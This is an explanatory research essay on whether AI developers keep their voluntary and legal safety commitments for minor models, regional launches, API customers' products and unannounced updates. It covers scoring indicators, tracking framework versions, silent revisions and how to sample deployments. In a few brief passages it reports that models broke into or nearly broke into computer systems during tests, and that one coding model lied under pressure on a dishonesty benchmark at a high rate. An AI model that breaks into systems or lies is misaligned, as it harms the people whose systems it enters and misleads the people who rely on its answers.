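# Do AI developers' safety commitments hold in low-visibility deployments?

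## What developers promised, and which deployments few people watch

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test their systems for danger, what they will publish about the results, which safeguards they will keep in place, and when they will hold back a release. Most date from 2023 or later. Governments asked for many of them, and companies that break them usually face no legal penalty. Journalists and researchers who check the promises tend to look at the biggest launches, but developers also release smaller products, products for a single country, models for other companies to build on, and unpublicized updates.

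A model is the trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces a reply. Most people use one through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. The app usually adds parts of its own, such as a filter on certain requests or standing instructions that the user never sees. Other companies reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to it without the developer's app. A company that builds a product this way is an API customer, and the named address it sends requests to is an endpoint. The developer can change the model behind an endpoint without changing the endpoint's name.

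A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A system card, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a particular model and reports its safety tests and safeguards. Outsiders can use the card to see whether the developer applied its framework to that model.

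### The promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Two of the eight items in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* bear most directly on individual releases. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find out what harm they can do) before all major public releases. The testing was to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new model, with its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness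 and adversarial test results. The other six items cover sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching social risks, and working on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". On a plain reading, this excludes a small, cheap model released a month after a company's best one. The companies also meant the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and it is debatable how much of the list later laws have displaced.

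The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also voluntary, followed in May 2024 at a Seoul summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online AI policy archive, lists sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included more names by February 2025.

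Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it the company must

- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without further safeguards,
- explain how it will keep its models below them, and
- describe what it will do if a model reaches one.

In the extreme case, each signatory promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Beyond the framework, signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, taking into account the context in which people will use the model. They also agreed to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. If they change their approach, they must publish an update with reasons. But the commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose systems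 that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to that month's version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen at Seoul. The other six from Seoul, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on METR's list. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting a deployment in only nine. It also counted nine that cover when or how often the company tests. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. An outsider can check a release against a rule like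 that more easily than against a general statement of concern.

Two more agreements came in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is a set of internal controls, which are meant to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, both in training and after deployment, and to stop models from breaking into computer systems. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had done this or come close to it during tests. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses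 them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. The article mentions no promise to publish the findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also noted that the companies were already doing some of the things in the accord or had promised them before. Critics they interviewed objected to the vague language and to putting so much faith in self-policing. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed on the text, but those two companies did not sign it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, found no penalties or timeline in the accord.

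The administration's AI task force set some deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone has audited any of its products.

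The Paris Call, a diplomatic declaration of 9 November 2026, came between the accord and its deadlines. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists the signatories. They are the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Developers of frontier models committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a means of shutting down model operations within their control. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer could decide that a minor release does not warrant it. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their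 evaluations in a standard format. If they do, it will be much easier to compare a small release with a large one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on all four lists. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the accord. So the same lapse might breach one developer's commitments but not another's.

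### Where a promise becomes a duty

California and the European Union have each put law behind the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires a "large frontier developer" to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, according to the passage METR quoted. The company still chooses most of the content. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this design as one in which companies devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. In Europe the binding text is the AI Act, and companies may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with it. For each serious risk they identify, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one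 that the model has not yet reached.

The important part of SB 53 for low-visibility deployments is the trigger for a public report. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Deployment includes making the model available to other companies, so a release through the API alone counts. A new app or a launch in another country does not trigger a report if the underlying model has not changed. It is less clear which updates do, because the statute does not define "substantially modified". The developer is the first to decide whether an update qualifies, and outsiders may not know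 that the model has changed.

### Four kinds of low-visibility deployment

A flagship release is a launch that the developer presents as its main new model and that the press covers widely. A low-visibility deployment is a release or product that few outsiders examine. It may still have a great many users. There are four kinds, and the examples here are only illustrations, with no suggestion that anyone broke a promise:

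- A minor product is a model or tool that the developer offers alongside its main one. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, which are cheap and suit bulk work such as translating or sorting text, are of this kind.
- A regional launch reaches one country or a few. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a low-priced subscription, in August 2025, it sold it only in India at first.
- An API customer's product runs on the developer's model under another company's name. Snapchat's chatbot My AI, which came out in 2023, used OpenAI's technology, but Snap designed the product and decided how to present it.
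- An unannounced update is a change to a deployed model that the developer does not disclose. Suppose a developer retrains the model behind an endpoint on a Tuesday. On Wednesday its customers send the same requests to the same address, and a different model answers them.

These kinds of low-visibility deployment overlap. An API customer may launch in only one country, and an unannounced update can reach the flagship app months after reviewers have finished with it. Visibility is a matter of degree, so anyone who compares high- and low-visibility deployments has to decide where to divide them before looking at the results.

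### The question and two expectations

The question is whether developers keep a smaller share of the applicable promises in low-visibility deployments than in flagship releases. Most of the promises cover only some models, so the share counts only those that apply to a given deployment. Suppose ten promises apply to a flagship and the developer keeps nine, while four apply to a minor product and the developer keeps three. The developer broke one promise in each case but kept 90 percent for the flagship and 75 percent for the minor product. If no promises apply to a product, there is no share to calculate, and its users may have little protection even though the developer has broken no promises. The number of applicable promises is therefore worth reporting alongside the share.

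One reason to expect a lower share is that a company loses less from a lapse when fewer people are watching. Suppose that proper testing and documentation of a release cost a company *c*, that outsiders notice a lapse with probability *p*, and that the company loses *L* in reputation, customers and political goodwill if they do. A company that considered only its own interests would skip the work whenever *c* is greater than *p* × *L*. For a flagship release, *p* is close to one and *L* is large. For a regional launch, both are probably smaller, while *c* need not shrink in proportion. The incentive to skip the work is stronger when the promise is voluntary, because *L* then includes no fine. The model is crude. Many people inside these companies care about safety for its own sake, and a serious accident in an obscure product could still badly damage a company. Lapses can also happen without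 any such calculation, sometimes because nobody on a small product team has the job of writing the system card.

The other expectation is that much of the apparent gap will turn out to be harmless. A weaker model may need less testing. If a developer has tested its strongest model for help with biological weapons and found it well below the threshold, repeating every test on a smaller relative would add little information, and a short system card would reflect a sensible use of the framework. This argument is weaker for a small model with special training in, say, programming, which could be better at hacking than a larger general one. It also doesn't apply where the model is the same and only the product differs.

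In those cases the argument is about whether the safeguard is part of the model. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training normally applies in an API customer's product as much as in the developer's own app. Filters, age checks and account monitoring often run outside the model, and an API customer may have to supply its own. A promise to train a model to refuse could therefore hold equally well in ChatGPT and in an API customer's chatbot, while a promise to monitor for misuse held only in ChatGPT.

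## Turning a promise into yes-or-no questions

In one of the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children. Nobody can check a promise like that as written, because it doesn't define when a company has done enough. Researchers therefore break a commitment into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions that are drawn from its wording and can be answered with evidence. They have to write these questions carefully, because the answer can depend on which models the commitment covers and which version of it was in force on the day of a release.

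### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each drawn from an excerpt of the text. They scored sixteen companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, for 480 scores in all. Fifteen of the companies signed the commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

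Each indicator needed a criterion, because even a short excerpt can mean several things. For example, the companies promised to report the safety evaluations they had conducted. They got a point only if the published evaluations covered severe risks such as biological weapons or child safety, so tests for toxic or biased language were not enough. Five of the sixteen companies got the point. For the promise about trust and safety teams, only Google and Inflection met the criterion, which was to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

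Two of the researchers independently answered all 480 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole group then settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording and to doubts about how a commitment applied to a particular company. Disagreement is likely to be at least as high if the exercise is repeated with smaller products, because the commitments cover them in even less detail.

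OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 percent). The average score was about 53 percent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect unreleased model weights, where the average was 17 percent.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish how they were keeping their word, and some had good reason not to, since a full account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming because nothing showed that they covered the risks in the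 commitment. Amazon got a zero for reporting on adversarial testing because it described its tests without giving the results. That zero is much closer to a broken promise, since Amazon had promised to publish the results.

Points can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues often awarded them when an indicator did not apply to a company. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so it got all four points for watermarking them. Without those four, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77 percent instead of 80. Palantir received seven of the 14 points on its detailed score sheet this way. Its case also seems to explain why the paper gives the average for weight security as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, and the lower one counts it as zero.

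For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed only each company's flagship: o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, and Gemini 1.0 for Google. They chose flagships because the commitments refer to companies' most advanced models, though they acknowledged that the text might also cover other models. A company could therefore have documented its other models badly without losing points on these indicators.

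### Which models a promise covers

A scope clause limits which models or releases a commitment covers. The White House commitments have had two scope clauses. Wang and colleagues point out that the version seven companies signed in July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The September version introduced the wording quoted earlier, which compares a new model with the company's own best.

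Suppose a single score could measure how powerful a model is, and the best model in the industry scores 100 while a certain company's best scores 80. If the company releases a new flagship that scores 90, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. If it releases a cheap model that scores 60, neither wording covers it. Under these commitments, the company has then promised no red-teaming or safety report for the cheap model, even if ten times as many people use it as use the flagship.

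The word "current" in the July wording is also ambiguous. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of released models that a new one would have to beat. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment covers many cheap models from 2026, because they easily outperform GPT-4. If it means the time of each new model's release, the commitment covers only a model that beats everything on the market. The second reading fits the purpose of the text better, and I think most lawyers would agree, but a checker should state which reading they used.

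The word "overall" also limits the commitment to test for hacking ability. A small programming model that beats its developer's flagship only at hacking would probably not be more powerful overall, so the commitment would not cover it. The Seoul commitments are a little wider because they include models that merely match the most advanced ones, but a deliberately small model usually does not match them either.

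Safety frameworks also have scope clauses, which can be hard to find. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out one in a footnote to the second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025. The footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing model by distilling it (training a new model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely). If the original is below the "High" threshold, the new model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Distilling and quantising are standard ways to make a cheap version of an expensive model, so the footnote is directly relevant to minor products. For someone writing indicators, this means the framework may allow a missing test result for such a product.

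### What the existing trackers score

Several organisations keep track of developers' promises. Few of them look below the level of the company.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded all sixteen original Seoul signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker just after the deadline for publishing their frameworks. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The grades depend on whether a company published an adequate framework, not on what it did when it next released a model.

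In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving a phrase like "we may consider" a lower mark than "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers excluded system cards because a card reports what a company did for one model at one time. They acknowledge that a company would therefore keep its score even if it broke every promise in its framework.

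The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss had 33 indicators in six areas, and covered research and system cards as well as frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on some matters, and AI Lab Watch also assessed things outside the frameworks.

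The Midas Project's second tracker, the Watchtower, comes closest to tracking individual products. It logs policy changes and apparent violations, some of which concern a single release, such as an update to Google's "Deep Think" mode that Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But the log can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because it omits releases, such as those of minor models, where the company did everything it promised.

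| Tracker | What it assesses | Separate results for minor products? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies, on 30 indicators | No; flagships only |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Companies, on the frameworks they promised at Seoul | No |
| Watchtower | Policy changes and apparent violations | Some entries, no scores |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of twelve frameworks, on 65 criteria | No |
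| AI Safety Index | Companies, on a wide range of safety practices | No |

None of these scores could show whether a company treats its flagship better than its minor products. A company that documents one famous model and neglects five obscure ones can get the same score as a company that documents all six. The indicators are still useful because most of them can be applied to one product at a time.

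### Finding the version in force

Developers rewrite their safety frameworks, so an indicator has to use the text that applied when the product came out. Choosing the right version requires the product's release date, which for a product on an API may be earlier than the announcement, and a dated list of every version of the framework. Zhu built such a list for all twelve companies that had published a framework. The best sources were the companies' own pages and version histories, followed by announcement posts and then copies in the Internet Archive. Zhu never treated a gap in the numbering as evidence that a version existed, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file so that others could check whether they had the same one.

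Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is dated 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. Much of the testing for a release like that happens weeks earlier, under the older version. It seems fairest to check a promise about testing against the version in force when the tests took place, if the system card gives the dates, and a promise about conditions for release against the version in force on release day. If the two versions lead to different answers, the record should include both answers.

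The version number alone doesn't reliably identify a framework's text. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with a changed text under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's name. The exception was version 1.1 of Meta's framework. The copy that replaced it in March 2025 dropped the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so a model that only equalled the best in the industry was no longer covered. Two people checking the same Meta release against "version 1.1" could therefore have reached opposite answers about whether the framework applied.

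New laws should make it somewhat easier to tell which version of a framework was in force when a model was released. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. So a company could change its framework, release a model a week later and publish the change two weeks after that. Checking again a month after the release, before settling on a version, should catch such a change.

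### How much changes without notice

Zhu measured how far a checker could rely on a company's own summary of what changed instead of comparing the framework versions themselves. The study followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may".

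A change counted as material if it altered at least one of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will publish
- what has to happen after a given test result

Zhu then read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and asked what someone who read only that account would learn. A change counted as announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It counted as silent if the account did not identify even the group.

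The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It comes in two forms, depending on what one does with the partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64 percent, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent. Microsoft had the highest strict rate, 86 percent, with a changelog of six items for 21 material changes. The lowest was 48 percent, for a Google DeepMind revision in April 2026.

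Google DeepMind only partly announced one change in its previous revision. A threshold had concerned AI that substantially accelerated AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with its rate in 2020–2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said that it had sharpened its definitions of such thresholds. An outsider could have tried to work out whether development had doubled in speed, but would find it much harder to show a substantial acceleration compared with an unspecified period.

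Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because it leaves out 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. If those additions count as changes, the share falls to just under half.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and the pattern held in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies were about as likely to mention a weakening in some form as a strengthening, but they were less likely to describe it clearly enough for a reader to know what had happened.

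These numbers depend heavily on coding by AI models. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a small sample of the rest. When the same model repeated the coding three times, it disagreed with the earlier codes often enough that Zhu went back over 249 rows. That review and a further blind check lowered the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. They nearly always agreed with Zhu about which changes were material, but only about three-quarters of the time about whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

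The strict rate looks reasonably solid, since it changed by only a few points after the review and with a different coder. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain because it depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced, where the coders disagreed most. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, but suggests that changelog writers may be keener to describe the new things they have built. The motive makes little difference to someone checking a release. A changelog will omit or vaguely describe more than half of the material changes, so the checker has to read both versions.

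A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, makes that quicker. Zhu found five material changes in one revision for which Anthropic published a redline. The redline showed all five, but the accompanying written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned.

### Anthropic's policy and its second document

Anthropic published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, the company promised to compare each model in training with the model that required its stricter security standard, ASL-3. If the new model was about as capable and the standard was not yet in place, Anthropic would pause the training. Version 3.0 has no such general promise. Anthropic instead promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and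 only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

In its announcement, the company described the new commitments as more realistic and still difficult, and argued that some risks need action by the whole industry. Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. If finding a dangerous ability would force a costly halt while competitors carried on, there would be "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Chris Painter, a director of METR, found the changes understandable but perhaps a bad sign.

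Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight, because a promise that tempts a company to misjudge its own test results can do harm. But any company could make the same argument about any promise that is burdensome to keep. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, takes the episode as evidence that companies abandon voluntary promises when those promises conflict with releasing a model.

Anthropic announced the end of the pause commitment but left many other changes unannounced. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted in version 3.0, 58 were unannounced by the strict standard and 27 even by the lenient one, although the company's account of the revision runs to more than 14,000 words. One change it never identified was the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards in future. The policy also no longer includes commitments on security audits. A looser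 version of them is in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but the announcement doesn't connect the two.

Anthropic had published the compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires such a framework, and a developer that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million. Gallagher calls Anthropic's framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On that reading, only Anthropic's vague promises are legally enforceable, because its detailed ones are voluntary. The framework does go beyond the law in one respect, by promising a published changelog along with the justification that California requires.

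A checker needs a separate set of indicators and a separate version history for each of the two documents. A product that Anthropic released in mid-April 2026, for example, came out under version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and version 1.1 of the compliance framework. The text of the policy is easy to find, but when Zhu looked for the text of the framework, Anthropic had withdrawn that version from the site that hosts it. According to the framework's changelog, version 1.1 revised the risk tiers in all four categories of risk. Unless somebody kept a copy, a checker can't answer a question about those tiers.

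### One promise, four answers

An indicator for a single product needs more than yes and no. Four answers cover the cases that have come up so far:

- **Met:** the promise covered the deployment, and evidence shows that the developer kept it.
- **Not met:** the promise covered the deployment, and evidence shows that the developer did not keep it. Only this answer is a breach.
- **Not covered:** the promise did not apply to the deployment, or was not in force at the time.
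- **Cannot tell:** the promise applied, or may have applied, but the evidence does not settle the matter.

For example, xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, covering malicious use of its models and loss of control over them. For loss of control, the framework set a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure. The December 2025 version gives the condition for deploying a system as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

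A question about the company might be "Has xAI set a measurable limit on dishonesty?" The answer was yes from August, regardless of what xAI released afterward. To ask about a product instead, the checker adds the product and the date: "When xAI released this model, was its dishonesty rate on MASK below 50 percent?" The exact wording of the promise matters because it requires a rate of less than one in two. A model that lied in exactly half of the cases would fail, but it would pass under a loose paraphrase such as "no more than 50 percent."

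Next comes coverage. The sentence refers to deploying a system and has no exception for small or specialised ones, so it appears to cover minor products. The evidence is whatever MASK result xAI has published for the model, normally in its model card. Applied to four releases, two of them invented, the indicator gives four different answers:

| Release | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, 2025 | Published rate of 49 percent | Met |
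| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Published rate of 71.9 percent | Not met |
| An invented translation model, October 2025 | No published MASK result | Cannot tell |
| An invented model, July 2026 | xAI's version of 30 June 2026 no longer has the numerical limit | Not covered |

Grok Code Fast 1 is the kind of minor product that company-level scores leave out. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, describes it as a fast and efficient model for programming. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch had noticed the problem. xAI explained in the model card, quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that the result raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. That may be a reason to think the release was safe, but the limit had no exception for programming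 models, so the answer to the indicator is still "not met", and xAI's explanation belongs in a note beside it.

The invented model from July 2026 needs a second indicator. xAI's newer text, which would apply to this model, still requires the company to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. But the text gives no number, so an outsider would have to answer "cannot tell" unless xAI published its reasoning.

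The checker should settle which version applied and whether it covered the product before looking at any results, since someone who has already seen a bad score may be tempted to read the scope clause generously. If the wording supports two readings, the checker can answer under each. Two people should answer separately, as Wang and colleagues did, and report how often they agreed.

The four answers then have to be converted into a share of promises kept. Wang and colleagues give a zero for both "not met" and "cannot tell", and a point for both "met" and many cases of "not covered". This causes limited distortion when every company is judged on a well-documented flagship, but it could badly distort a comparison with minor products, which tend to have fewer documents and more exemptions. Counting missing documents as failures would make minor products look worse than they are, while counting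 exemptions as successes would make them look better.

"Not covered" answers therefore stay out of the share, and "cannot tell" answers should appear as a range. Take the developer from the earlier example, which kept nine of ten promises for its flagship and three of four for a minor product. Suppose the answer was "cannot tell" for one more flagship promise and three more for the minor product. If all of these were broken, the developer kept 9 of 11 promises for the flagship (82 percent) and 3 of 7 for the minor product (43 percent). If all were kept, the figures are 10 of 11 (91 percent) and 6 of 7 (86 percent). The ranges overlap, so the checker could not yet conclude that the developer had kept a smaller share of its promises for the minor product.

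## Listing the deployments and drawing a sample

To learn how a developer usually behaves, a checker needs a list of everything the developer deployed in a given period and a fair way to choose which entries to check. Comparing one flagship with one minor product isn't enough. Compiling the list takes some work, because developers spread the information over several pages and some deployments appear on none of them.

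### Finding the deployments

OpenAI's *Changelog* for its API is a good place to start. It lists eight models that the company released or made generally available in September 2026. Only one, GPT-6 Astra, was a flagship. The others were three cheaper text models, two image models, a voice model and a biology model for approved customers.

The changelog leaves out changes that OpenAI makes only in ChatGPT. For example, it omits the 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, which was meant to better recognise and support people in distress. That update is listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and matters more for safety than most of the changelog's entries. The release notes, in turn, omit GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model that OpenAI released through the API in March 2026.

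Some deployments appear on neither page. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. If the version had caused no trouble, outsiders might never have heard of it. Other changes are listed under a later date. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a reply, but the change appears in the notes under 4 February. A checker's list should have separate columns for the date of the change and the date of the notice.

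Most APIs can return a list of the models currently offered. A checker who saves that list every day can see when names appear and disappear. But the list may omit models that only approved customers can use, and it won't show when a developer puts a new model behind an old name.

Developers announce retirements on deprecation pages, which are useful for finding old versions still in service. For example, OpenAI's page lists two dated versions of one speech model. But these pages cover only models with a retirement date, and OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, so someone who checks once a quarter could miss one altogether. In November 2026, a user reported on the OpenAI community forum that the retirement of two speech models was missing from the page. The page now includes both, with a notice date of 1 October. If the report was right, OpenAI added the entries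 later, and only a saved copy of the page would show when.

Cloud companies sell the same models under their own rules. The OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock service vary by region. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, a "deprecated" model is closed to new customers but still works for existing ones. A checker who opens a new account could therefore conclude that a model has been withdrawn while existing customers still depend on it.

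For regional launches, a checker can search each country's app store for the developer's name. This misses websites and anything the developer switches on inside an existing app, such as the ChatGPT Go subscription in India. Models that anyone can download are easier to list, and if a public site hosts all of them, a checker can examine every one instead of drawing a sample. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered about two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that 67 percent had a model card.

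Products built by API customers are the hardest deployments to list, because developers seldom name those customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred questions, including one about the top five outside products that use the company's flagship model. How models are used after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

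Auditors have a similar problem with incomplete records. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of American listed companies, warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for missing sales, the auditor might start from shipping documents and check each one against the books. Someone checking whether a list of AI deployments is complete can likewise start from news reports, customer complaints or app-store charts, and look up each product in the list.

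Two separate searches also give an estimate of how many deployments are still missing. Suppose one search finds 90 deployments and another finds 60, with 45 in both. The second search found half of the 90, so it probably found about half of all deployments. That makes about 120 in total, of which the two searches together found 105, so about 15 are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same well-known products, as they probably will. It also can't account for unannounced updates that leave no trace in either search, so a sample from the list does not cover them.

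### Model, version, product or country

An entry on the list could be a model, a version of a model, a product, or a product in one country, and the choice changes the count. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest, an endpoint that follows the model in ChatGPT, is one entry in a list of names but five in a list of versions, because the changelog has new versions for 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026.

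The wording of the promise should determine what the checker lists. The checker needs a list of models if the developer promised a report on each new model, or a list of products if it promised to keep a filter running. Age checks may need a separate entry for each country. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines a part, such as a model on its own, and draws a conclusion about the whole system. For example, tests of the model alone would not show whether a companion app built on it protects teenagers.

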